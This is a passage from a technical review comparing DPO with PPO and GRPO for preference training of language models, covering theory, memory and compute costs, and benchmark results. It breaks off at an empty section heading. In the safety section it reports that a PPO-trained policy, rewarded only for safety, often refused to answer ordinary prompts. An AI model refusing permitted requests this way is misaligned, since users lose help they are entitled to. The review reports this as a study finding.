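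*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* adds that when the policy can't reproduce the true preferences, the result also depends on how often each pair occurs in the data, because DPO fits the closest match and weights each pair by its frequency. In the example with a restricted policy, suppose the dataset compared answers 1 and 3 twice as often as the other pairs. The probabilities DPO gives the three answers would change from a third each to about 75%, 5% and 20%, even though the preferences were the same. A restricted reward model has the same weakness, since its loss weights the pairs in the same way. If a network can represent the true preferences exactly, the frequencies don't matter with enough data.

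Shi and colleagues prove that when the policy is limited, online DPO can do no better than offline DPO and worse than RLHF, even with a sampling method designed to bring it close to RLHF's objective. This suggests that the source of the answers doesn't explain the whole gap between DPO and RLHF. But online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RLHF when the reward model and the policy have the same limits. Online DPO fits preferences most closely on answers the current policy generates, while RLHF's reward model is trained on the reference model's answers before the policy starts to change.

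Online DPO can also do worse than RLHF when the networks have no such limits. Its loss approximates RLHF's objective only if its implicit rewards are already close to the true ones, and the approximation gets worse as the range of rewards grows. Shi and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-large by multiplying the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage at the larger multipliers.

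### Learning from a limited number of pairs

With limited data, RLHF may need fewer preference pairs than DPO, even if both networks can represent the solution. Swamy and colleagues' argument that judging is simpler than writing also suggests this, and Shi and colleagues prove it for a constructed task in which the policy writes two tokens. A reward model describes the first token by $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect the true reward. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error can fall to roughly $k \log d / n$, while DPO's can't fall below roughly $d/n$.

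The difference arises because the best probability for the first token depends on both its own reward and the possible second tokens. That dependence can involve all $d$ features, while the reward model only has to learn the $k$ features that affect the reward.

Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which about 4 to 8% of a reward model's features were enough. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k \log d$ is about 345. If we ignore the constants in the two formulas, RLHF would then need roughly a third as many pairs as DPO for the same error.

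Reaching an error of $k \log d / n$ requires searching for the best small set of features, which is generally impractical when there are many features. A computationally efficient method has a weaker error bound of $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. Ignoring constants, this bound is lower than $d/n$ only with fewer than about $d^2/(k \log d)$ pairs, but the proof of DPO's limit requires about $d^2$ pairs or more. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the efficient method. It also covers only two-token answers, and developers don't normally train reward models to use few features.

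Experiments give more direct evidence. Shi and colleagues started from the same GPT-2-large model and trained both a reward model and DPO's implicit reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs of answers, labeled by which answer was better or safer. The reward model learned the preferences more accurately when there were few pairs. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' tests, where implicit rewards were less accurate on familiar kinds of answers, though sensitivity to wording could also explain that lower accuracy.

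### A reference model that favours the worse answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues make the broadest challenge to the equivalence in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They claim that the two methods optimise the same objective only if RLHF's best policy gives every chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. This requires

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)}{\beta}$$

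Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5, the reward difference is 1, and beta is 1. The left side is −3.9 and the right side is −1, so the condition fails. Under the reference model, the rejected answer is 50 times as likely as the chosen one. The optimal policy multiplies the chosen answer's odds relative to the rejected one by $e$, or about 2.7, which still leaves the rejected answer about 18 times as likely.

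That policy is optimal for the objective both methods share. RLHF with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimiser would also favour the rejected answer by 18 to 1, because at a beta of 1 the gain in reward is too small to offset the penalty for moving further from the reference model. A developer who dislikes the result can lower beta. Below about 0.26 the optimal policy favours the chosen answer, and at 0.1 it does so by about 440 to 1. The developer can also start from a better reference model, for example by first running SFT on the chosen answers, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend for public datasets.

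Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's optimum has this property, and they grant in their appendix that the algebra in DPO's derivation holds either way. They argue that the objectives differ because DPO keeps pushing the chosen answer up, past RLHF's optimum. As proof, they show that a policy slightly more favourable to the chosen answer has a lower DPO loss. But their calculation counts only labels in favour of that answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward difference of 1, 27% of labels should favour the other answer. When the loss includes those labels, its average is 0.58 at RLHF's optimum and rises to 0.86 if the implicit reward difference grows to 3.

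In this proof, DPO and RLHF differ because the labels are one-sided, which is the same problem of near-certain preferences. The condition doesn't cause the difference, since the proof would work just as well with a reference model that already favoured the chosen answer. DPO also departs from RLHF's optimum here by favouring the human choice more strongly than that optimum does.

They also argue that DPO's training signal can become too weak before the chosen answer is more likely than the rejected one. The size of the effect depends on how much less likely the chosen answer is at the start. With beta at 0.1 and reference probabilities of 0.01 for the chosen answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the pair's weight in the gradient falls only from 0.5 to 0.40 by the time the two are equally likely. If the chosen answer's log probability starts 47 below the rejected answer's, the weight falls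 to about 0.009 by that point.

Such large differences are common. Yang and colleagues found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1, and the log ratios in the reference model had a standard deviation of 46.7. Many of these cases may reflect answer length rather than a poor reference model. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to be lower for longer answers. If the average is −0.5 per token, 100 extra tokens lower the total by 50. A detailed answer can be less probable than a short, bad one just because there are so many ways to write it.

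IPO has a similar limitation. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss can still rank a pair wrongly if the reference model makes the rejected answer likely enough relative to the chosen one. In the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, such a policy would make the rejected answer about 30 times as likely as the chosen one at a beta of 1. At a beta of 0.1, the chosen answer would be about 3 times as likely as the rejected one.

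Yang and colleagues propose Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds to RLHF's objective a direct incentive to make chosen answers more probable than rejected ones. In practice, CPO uses the DPO loss but requires the chosen answer to lead the rejected one by a larger margin. With the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model, the model trained with CPO won 26.6% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after length correction, only slightly more than the 25.1% for DPO.

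The difference was larger when they deliberately made the reference model worse by training it on rejected answers from part of the dataset, then ran both methods on the remaining pairs. GPT-4.1 was the judge.

| Share of data used to worsen the reference model | Pairs that fail the condition | DPO win rate | CPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
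| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

A bad reference model is therefore a practical problem for DPO, and changing the objective can reduce it. But Yang and colleagues did not run RLHF from the same reference models. RLHF might have done no better than DPO, since its optimum depends on the reference model in the same way.

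## What each method costs

DPO takes fewer resources to run than classical RLHF, whether or not the two produce the same policy. The size of the saving depends on what is counted. Memory and processor time are fairly easy to compare, but the effort of getting a run to work is harder to measure. Quoted costs for DPO also often leave out the cost of the answers and labels it learns from.

### Memory

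The totals below are for a model with 8 billion parameters. A common way of training needs 16 bytes of memory for every parameter that changes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. The totals are calculated from these assumptions, not measured, and they leave out activations (intermediate results that the backward pass needs) and the caches that speed up text generation.

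| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy: 128 GB | Reference model: 16 GB | 144 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy: 128 GB | None | 128 GB |
| PPO | Policy and value model: 256 GB | Reward and reference models: 32 GB | 288 GB |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | Policy: 128 GB | Reward and reference models: 32 GB | 160 GB |

PPO needs twice as much memory as DPO, mostly because of the value model. A developer could reduce PPO's memory use to about 162 GB by using value and reward models with 1 billion parameters each. But Ivison and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to train a 13-billion-parameter policy, and the reward model's frozen weights alone would take up 140 GB.

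DPO needs only two reference probabilities per pair, so storing them for the 60,908 pairs in Ivison and colleagues' main dataset takes about half a megabyte. The reference model can then be removed from memory, which saves 16 GB of 144, or 11%, in the 8-billion-parameter example. Lambert puts the saving near 50% of peak memory. The percentage depends on how much memory the policy uses. If eight GPUs split the policy's 128 GB but each holds a full copy of the reference model, each GPU uses 16 GB for the policy and 16 GB for the reference model, so removing the reference model halves the total.

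The saving can also reach 50% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and freezes the rest. The policy then takes up little more than the 16 GB of its frozen weights, about the same as the reference model. But some software computes the reference probabilities by switching off the added weights, so there is no separate reference model to remove.

Real runs need far more memory than these totals. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a GRPO run on a 7-billion-parameter model used up to 89 GiB on each of eight GPUs, or about 710 GiB in total. Activations, generation caches and duplicated weights probably account for most of the difference.

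### Forward and backward passes

In a forward pass, a network processes text and produces its outputs. A backward pass then calculates how to change each weight. The next table shows the number of each for one answer if all the networks are the same size, the reward comes from a learned model, and training uses each answer for one update.

| Per answer | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | Already done | Token by token | Token by token |
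| Forward passes before the update | 1 (reference) | 4 (policy, reference, reward, value) | 3 (policy, reference, reward) |
| Forward passes in the update | 1 (policy) | 2 (policy, value) | 1 (policy) |
| Backward passes | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and writing an answer takes about as much as one forward pass if the software caches earlier results. Each answer used in training therefore takes about as much arithmetic as 4 forward passes in DPO, 11 in PPO and 7 in GRPO. A DPO pair has two answers, so it takes about 8, while a GRPO prompt with eight answers takes about 56.

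By the same count, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes to 3 per answer, so a DPO pair should take a little under three times as much compute as an SFT example of similar length. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that training with LoRA on one H100, a common data-centre GPU, takes about 11 hours for SFT and 33 for DPO, which is close to this ratio.

PPO requires less than three times as much arithmetic per answer as DPO. The difference in time is usually larger because language models write one token at a time. A finished answer of 1,000 tokens can go through the network in one forward pass, since every token is already known. Writing the same answer takes 1,000 passes because each token depends on those before it. In each of these passes, the GPU has to read all the weights from its memory. For 8 billion parameters that is 16 GB, which takes about 5 milliseconds at 3 terabytes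 per second, so the answer takes at least 5 seconds. Most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity is idle during that time.

Software that writes many answers at once can use each reading of the model's weights for all of them. In measurements from *TAILROLL* (2026), each answer progressed half as fast in a batch of 256 as it did alone, so total output per second was about 128 times as high.

Even with large batches, generation takes most of the time in online training. Ivison and colleagues found that it accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a step in a representative reinforcement learning run for the open Olmo 3 models took about 1,000 seconds, of which only 125 were spent on training. Generation's share is smaller when answers are short or scoring is slow. A GRPO step in *SetGRPO* (2026) took 82 seconds, including 48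 for writing answers and 18 for grading them.

### Measured training times

In the closest comparison, Ivison and colleagues (2024) trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model on the same preference dataset with both methods, using Google's TPU chips. DPO took 9 hours. PPO took 3 days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, so classical RLHF took about nine times as long. They used groups of 128 or 256 TPUs but give the size only for PPO (256). If DPO ran on 128, the ratio in TPU-hours would be about twice as high. DPO also went through the data three times, while PPO went through it once.

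Much of PPO's training time in this experiment was avoidable. When the researchers had the policy answer 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, training time fell from 60 hours to 12, compared with 9 for DPO. The average benchmark score dropped from 61.7 to 61.1, because the policy had changed slightly between generating some answers and training on them. A compromise, with 256 prompts and four answers to each, took 32 hours and scored 61.4.

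Olmo 3 provides more recent figures for a larger model. Ettinger and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter version with SFT, then DPO, then a form of GRPO. Testing a full set of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each rate, so one DPO run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The first reinforcement learning stage took about 5 days on what appear to have been 224 GPUs, or about 27,000 GPU-hours, including at least a day lost to instability. They later continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, adding about 113,000 GPU-hours. At their estimated rate of $2 per GPU-hour, one DPO run cost at most about $2,300, the first reinforcement learning stage about $54,000, and the continuation about $226,000.

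These stages did different jobs, so the figures don't measure the cost of reaching the same result. DPO trained the model on a fixed set of preference pairs, while reinforcement learning used other prompts and rewarded correct maths, working code and good chat answers. The developers also continued reinforcement learning because it was still improving the model. The comparison does show how much more computing power a developer may devote to reinforcement learning when both methods are available.

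The compute GRPO needs varies widely. The baseline run in *SetGRPO* used 23 GPU-hours, while *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* estimates about 152 for its 7-billion-parameter run. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports runs of 61 to 90 hours on 64 H100s, or roughly 3,900 to 5,800 GPU-hours, for models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. An elevenfold increase in model size therefore raised the time by only about half. A GPU-hour figure for GRPO is hard to interpret without the number of prompts, the length of the answers and the scoring method.

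### Tuning and repeating a run

An offline DPO run needs a dataset, a policy and either a reference model or its stored probabilities. Reinforcement learning also needs a source of rewards, software for fast text generation, and a way to send it new weights during training. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues ran code tests on a cloud service and hosted another 32-billion-parameter model as a judge. Their generation and training programs also calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token, so they had to correct for the difference in the loss.

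Both methods need tuning, but PPO has more settings that can interact. For DPO, Ivison and colleagues tried three values of beta and three learning rates, and the values an earlier project had recommended worked best. For PPO, they varied the KL coefficient, the batch size, the number of answers per update and how many times training reused those answers. Training sometimes collapsed when it made more than one pass through the prompts. The best KL coefficient was 0.05 with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and about 0.03 with a 70-billion-parameter one.

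The larger batches that saved so much time also made training very unstable. Most PPO implementations calculate the value model's predictions for a whole batch before the first update. With 512 prompts, those predictions became too outdated to guide the later updates. Ivison and colleagues fixed this by recalculating them before each update. DPO can't fail this way because it has no value model.

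Shorter runs also reduce the time lost to a mistake. In the 3 days that one PPO run took, the same group could have run DPO eight times. Ettinger and colleagues could try several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO, but found reinforcement learning experiments too long and expensive to test every choice. They developed the mixture of training prompts on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the larger one. However, an unstable computing cluster stretched DPO's 18 hours of training over several days.

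Offline DPO is easier to reproduce than PPO because every run can use the same answers in the same order. If a result changes, the developer has fewer possible causes to investigate. In PPO, a small difference early in training changes the answers the policy generates, which changes the data for every later update.

### Answers and labels

The labels cost the same if both methods use the same preference pairs. Human labels can cost more than the training. If an annotator earning $20 an hour took two minutes to compare each pair of answers, labelling 60,908 pairs would take about 2,000 hours and cost about $41,000. Training with one DPO setting at Olmo 3's scale would cost at most $2,300. A language model can label the pairs more cheaply, as GPT-4 did for the dataset of this size that Ivison and colleagues used.

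Somebody also has to generate the answers, whether the developer or whoever built the public dataset the developer downloads. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs by having a 32-billion-parameter model write each chosen answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model write each rejected one. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so they needed no judge. Long reasoning was expensive to generate, so they first tested mixtures of prompts using short answers, then generated long answers for the best three mixtures. The 18 hours of DPO training don't include this work.

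DPO can reuse the same answers in every run. A developer who tries nine settings on 60,908 pairs needs about 122,000 answers in total. Nine PPO runs with one answer to each of the same prompts would need about 548,000, because each run generates new ones. This reuse is a large part of DPO's saving for researchers who run many experiments on public data, but it matters less to a developer who builds a new dataset for a single run.

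Reinforcement learning also requires preparation. *Range-GRPO* (2026) timed one case in which preparing a reward model took 2.6 of 19 hours, and the reward model then occupied its own GPU during training. Before reinforcement learning on the smaller Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues generated eight answers to each candidate prompt and removed the prompts that were already easy for the model.

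Iterative DPO saves less than standard DPO because every round needs new answers and labels. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiment, each pair required 25 generated summaries and 25 reward-model passes before DPO training began. Iterative DPO still doesn't need a value model. Because its stages run one after another, the reward model doesn't have to share memory with the policy during training, and the software can generate all the answers for a round in large batches.

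Fully online DPO loses more of offline DPO's savings. If the reward and reference models stay loaded, the 8-billion-parameter example needs 160 GB, the same as GRPO, and the policy has to generate new answers for every update. Less frequent updates to the copy of the policy that generates answers, as in Meta's semi-online runs, reduce waiting but not the number of answers needed.

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) includes generating and scoring data, as well as training, in DPO's running time. Its basic runs took 2.99 hours with DPO and 2.92 with GRPO on eight GPUs. The researchers matched these times on purpose, so the similarity isn't evidence that the methods are equally efficient. Still, DPO can take as long as GRPO when it has to produce its own data.

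### How far reinforcement learning has become cheaper

GRPO has no value model, so it needs 160 GB in the 8-billion-parameter example, compared with 288 GB for PPO. With verifiable rewards, it doesn't need a reward model either. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, which makes the reference model unnecessary. Without the reward and reference models, GRPO needs 128 GB, the same as DPO with stored reference probabilities. It still needs extra memory for generation, and a judge model for open-ended answers would add to the total.

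Removing the value model saves less time than memory, because generation takes most of the time in both PPO and GRPO. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence ("critic" is another name for the value model). It compares the two methods with the same policy objective. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to complete command-line tasks, and hidden tests determined the reward. With 2,048 answers per update, GRPO and two versions of PPO scored within 0.6 points of one another, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less computing power.

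With fewer answers per update, the value model saved more compute than it used. PPO with 128 answers matched GRPO with 512, using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it needs many answers to average out the noise, while PPO's token-by-token advantages make better use of a small batch. The benefit shrinks as batches grow, because adding answers doesn't remove the errors in the value model's estimates.

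This result may not carry over fully to training on human preferences. Wei and colleagues used pass-or-fail rewards and let the value model see the hidden tests, which have no equivalent for most chat requests. They also did only one training run for each command-line setting. Still, the experiment shows that a method with fewer networks doesn't always use less compute. In a much smaller test, *OR Else* (2026) also found that GRPO took longer than PPO, partly because it wrote two answers to each prompt.

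Faster generation software has saved more time. In a simple system, a batch finishes only when its longest answer does. Olmo 3's answers averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of about 32,000, so waiting for the longest could have wasted up to 54% of generation capacity. Ettinger and colleagues instead started a new answer whenever one finished and kept generating while the policy trained. These and other improvements shortened a reinforcement learning run on the 7-billion-parameter model from about 15 days to 6, with similar results.

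Even then, generation used most of the computing power. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it took about 14 times as much as training for the 7-billion-parameter model and 5 times as much for the 32-billion-parameter one, though the GPU counts and idle time they report suggest about 10 times for the larger model. Longer answers have also offset some of the gains from better software. Ivison and colleagues limited PPO's answers to 1,024 tokens in 2024, while Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 on average. DPO also needs more computing power for longer answers, but it can still process each finished answer in a single pass.

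## Results when both methods learn from the same preferences

PPO's extra cost is justified only if it produces a better model from the same labels. Two 2024 studies tested this, and PPO beat DPO in most of their comparisons. Xu and colleagues covered dialogue, safety and competitive programming, while Ivison and colleagues used 11 general benchmarks. Nearly all their results come from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, and related models, so the scores are dated. The study designs still matter because later work relies on them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, cites both studies for its statement that well-tuned PPO can outperform DPO.

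### Dialogue

Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, for which the 2023 DPO experiments had no working PPO model. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 100 test prompts. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie if GPT-4's verdict changed. Four people also judged each pair.

| Comparison | Judge | PPO preferred | Tie | DPO preferred |
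|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO against DPO | GPT-4 | 42 | 28 | 30 |
| PPO against DPO | People | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| PPO against iterative DPO | GPT-4 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| PPO against iterative DPO | People | 38 | 29 | 33 |

PPO leads in every row, but 100 prompts is a small sample. If PPO and offline DPO were equally good, GPT-4's verdicts would still split 42 to 30 or more unevenly about one time in five. The human verdicts support GPT-4's, but they don't add prompts to the sample.

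The researchers also scored the answers with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which was not used in training. The SFT model averaged 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. By this measure, iterative DPO closed a little over 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

Both methods scored lower when trained on a subset of the pairs that covered only helpfulness. PPO's score fell to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544, barely above the SFT model's.

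### Safety and the effect of filtering

To test safety, Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They merged the labels into one preference, choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer answer otherwise. Two evaluation models from the dataset's creators graded the results. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a model from the same creators, so zero means equal to Beaver. These are the main results for Llama 2 7B.

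| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.1% | −2.12 |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

DPO seems to come close to PPO on safety, at 95.8% against 99.5%, but DPO trained on a filtered set of pairs and PPO on the full set. An appendix also gives PPO's results on the filtered sets, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Training pairs | DPO: safe | DPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe | PPO: helpfulness |
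|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 | 92.6% | +5.88 |
| Also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

On the full set, PPO's lead in safety was 28 points, far larger than the main results suggest. On the most heavily filtered set, PPO had no safety lead, and its answers were much less helpful than DPO's. Every pair left in that set contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one, so the reward model learned only about safety. Refusing is always safe, and PPO's policy often refused to answer. So even when both methods learn from the same pairs, which one does better can depend on the pairs.

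DPO was also more sensitive than PPO to the starting model. Starting from an SFT model trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, DPO gave safe answers only 55.4% of the time. Further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers brought the starting model closer to the preference data and raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. The same change raised PPO's figure only from 99.5% to 99.6%, although its helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 4.47.

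Iterative DPO solved the safety problem but not the helpfulness problem. Its share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after one round to 99.7% after two, while its helpfulness stayed near −3 through all four rounds. This is awkward for the view that fresh answers explain PPO's whole advantage. Iterative DPO had fresh answers and a reward model to label them, and its policy still ended up well behind PPO's in helpfulness. (Its answers were still less fresh than PPO's, though.)

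### Programming with test cases as the reward

In the programming experiments, test cases determined which programs were correct. Neither method used a learned reward model, so these results compare only how well each algorithm uses nearly perfect feedback. They don't show whether a reward model trained on human preferences is worth having.

The harder test was CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Each policy, built on Code Llama 34B, generated 1,000 programs per problem. These were screened with public tests, and ten were then run on hidden tests. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO 22.4%, iterative DPO 3.2% and DPO none. DeepMind's AlphaCode, with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4%.

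After one pass through the data, the model trained with DPO wrote meaningless fragments of code and scored zero from 1,000 attempts per problem. Its preference pairs came from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, not from the model's own attempts. The starting model also mattered. On APPS, another set of programming problems, DPO solved an average of 0.24% when it started from the pretrained Code Llama 13B and 12.8% when it started from a version that had gone through SFT. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

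PPO's own gains on APPS depended on size. The table gives the share of introductory problems that each model solved within five attempts.

| Model size | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

At 7 billion parameters, PPO did not beat SFT at any of the three difficulty levels. At 34 billion, PPO raised the share of competition-level problems solved from 3.9% to 9.1%. Iterative DPO never improved on SFT.

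DPO may still be able to learn from test results. The iterative version sampled five programs per problem, and for many problems none was correct. The researchers then used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, so much of the training data was not on-policy. In Meta's 2025 study, where the DPO pairs contrasted the model's own correct and incorrect attempts, online DPO matched GRPO on maths.

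### How an untuned baseline can mislead

Xu and colleagues also added three improvements to PPO one after another. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages in each batch to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. The second increased the batch size from the original 64 answers. The third let the reference model's parameters slowly follow the policy's instead of staying fixed.

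| Version | Dialogue score, 7B | APPS introductory, 34B | APPS competition, 34B | CodeContests within 1,000 attempts, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

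Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from, and it scored 16 points below iterative DPO. With all three changes, PPO scored 10 points above iterative DPO. The same changes made little difference on dialogue, so a PPO implementation that performs well on chat may still fail on code.

The same suspicion applies to the DPO runs. Xu and colleagues used a single learning rate, $10^{-6}$, and tried beta values between 0.05 and 0.2, for which the dialogue score ranged only from 0.597 to 0.611. Ivison and colleagues tried lower beta values and got their best results at 0.01, with half that learning rate. DPO might have done better in the 2024 dialogue and safety tests with similar settings, but it seems very unlikely that this would have closed a 28-point gap.

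### General benchmarks on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues ran the broader comparison. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2, an open model built on Llama 2, with both methods on each of five datasets. PPO's reward model and prompts came from the same dataset as DPO's pairs. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, but Chatbot Arena had only 20,465.

The next table shows PPO's score minus DPO's in each category, in points out of 100.

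| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| Helpful and Harmless | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
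| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Average | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO scored higher than DPO overall on every dataset, and its average lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant. Most of the category averages are less reliable than they look. Coding is the only category in which PPO scored higher on all five datasets. Its lead in reasoning comes mainly from the Nectar dataset and would be about 0.3 points without it.

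PPO's lead in safety comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers. Training on their votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO scored higher because it learned less of this preference. That may help a developer with messy data, but it isn't evidence that PPO learns preferences better.

The coding results were similar. The SFT model scored 45.1, while PPO's policies averaged 46.4 across the five datasets and DPO's averaged 43.5, so more than half of PPO's lead came from DPO making the model worse at code. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO's models were far more likely to work through a problem step by step, even without examples of this in the prompt, and suspect this explains the gains in reasoning.

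### Differences between datasets

The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice of method. On the five datasets, DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 to 61.0, a spread nine times PPO's average lead. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four datasets by at least 2.3 points. When Ivison and colleagues tried DPO on 14 datasets, the range widened to 9.5 points. The two lowest scores came from collections of Chatbot Arena votes, and both were below the SFT model's 56.8.

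Ivison and colleagues attribute the performance of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer to scoring separate qualities of each answer, such as helpfulness, before combining the scores. Dataset size doesn't explain the ranking. UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs did better than 500,000 from StackExchange, and HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs almost exactly matched the 158,530 from Helpful and Harmless (58.0 against 58.1).

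The quality of the answers made little difference to DPO's results. The researchers split UltraFeedback into three groups by the strength of the models that had written its answers, then trained DPO on 10,000 pairs from each. The overall score was 57.3 for the strongest group, 58.1 for the middle group and 57.5 for the weakest. The model being trained wrote none of these answers, so the test doesn't show whether on-policy data help. It suggests that, when the answers come from other models, reliable labels matter more than answer quality.

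Ivison and colleagues found that better preference data raised DPO's and PPO's scores by about the same amount. On UltraFeedback, the best of their five datasets, PPO led by 1.2 points, as large a lead as on any of the five. These results don't support Raheja and Pochhi's conclusion that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good.

More recent work also finds that data has large effects, though it studies DPO alone. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes UltraMix, a selection from several public datasets that gave better results than larger individual ones. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to withstand attacks that suppress its refusals. The attacks succeeded 25% of the time after DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs and 24% after DPO on only 1,000 high-quality ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5,406 filtered pairs worked better than the larger set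 they came from. Xu and colleagues similarly improved safety by filtering SafeRLHF, but their model became less helpful, so filtering can also remove data the model needs.

### What a larger reward model added

Ivison and colleagues also tested how much a reward model larger than the policy helps PPO. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs, and then ran PPO against each. RewardBench tests the reward model directly, while the last two columns describe the resulting policy. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

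| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Extra data improved the small reward model by almost 19 points on RewardBench but made the policy slightly worse. The large UltraFeedback reward model improved the policy by 0.6 points, mostly in maths. When the researchers used the same reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the large one raised the average score from 56.9 to 61.1. The large model was clearly better at scoring finished answers, but PPO turned little of that advantage into a better policy.

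The large reward model was more useful for a narrow goal. PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set raised test accuracy from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. Offline DPO couldn't have used these prompts because they had no preference labels. Adding maths and coding prompts to a general mixture didn't improve overall performance.

The ranking was the same on a newer model, a version of Llama 3 8B that scored 61.3 before preference training. DPO raised the score to 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 65.8. One sentence in the study describes DPO as the better method here, which contradicts the study's own results. In this case the broader mixture of prompts lowered the overall score to 58.9, below that of the starting model.

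### Comparisons on later models

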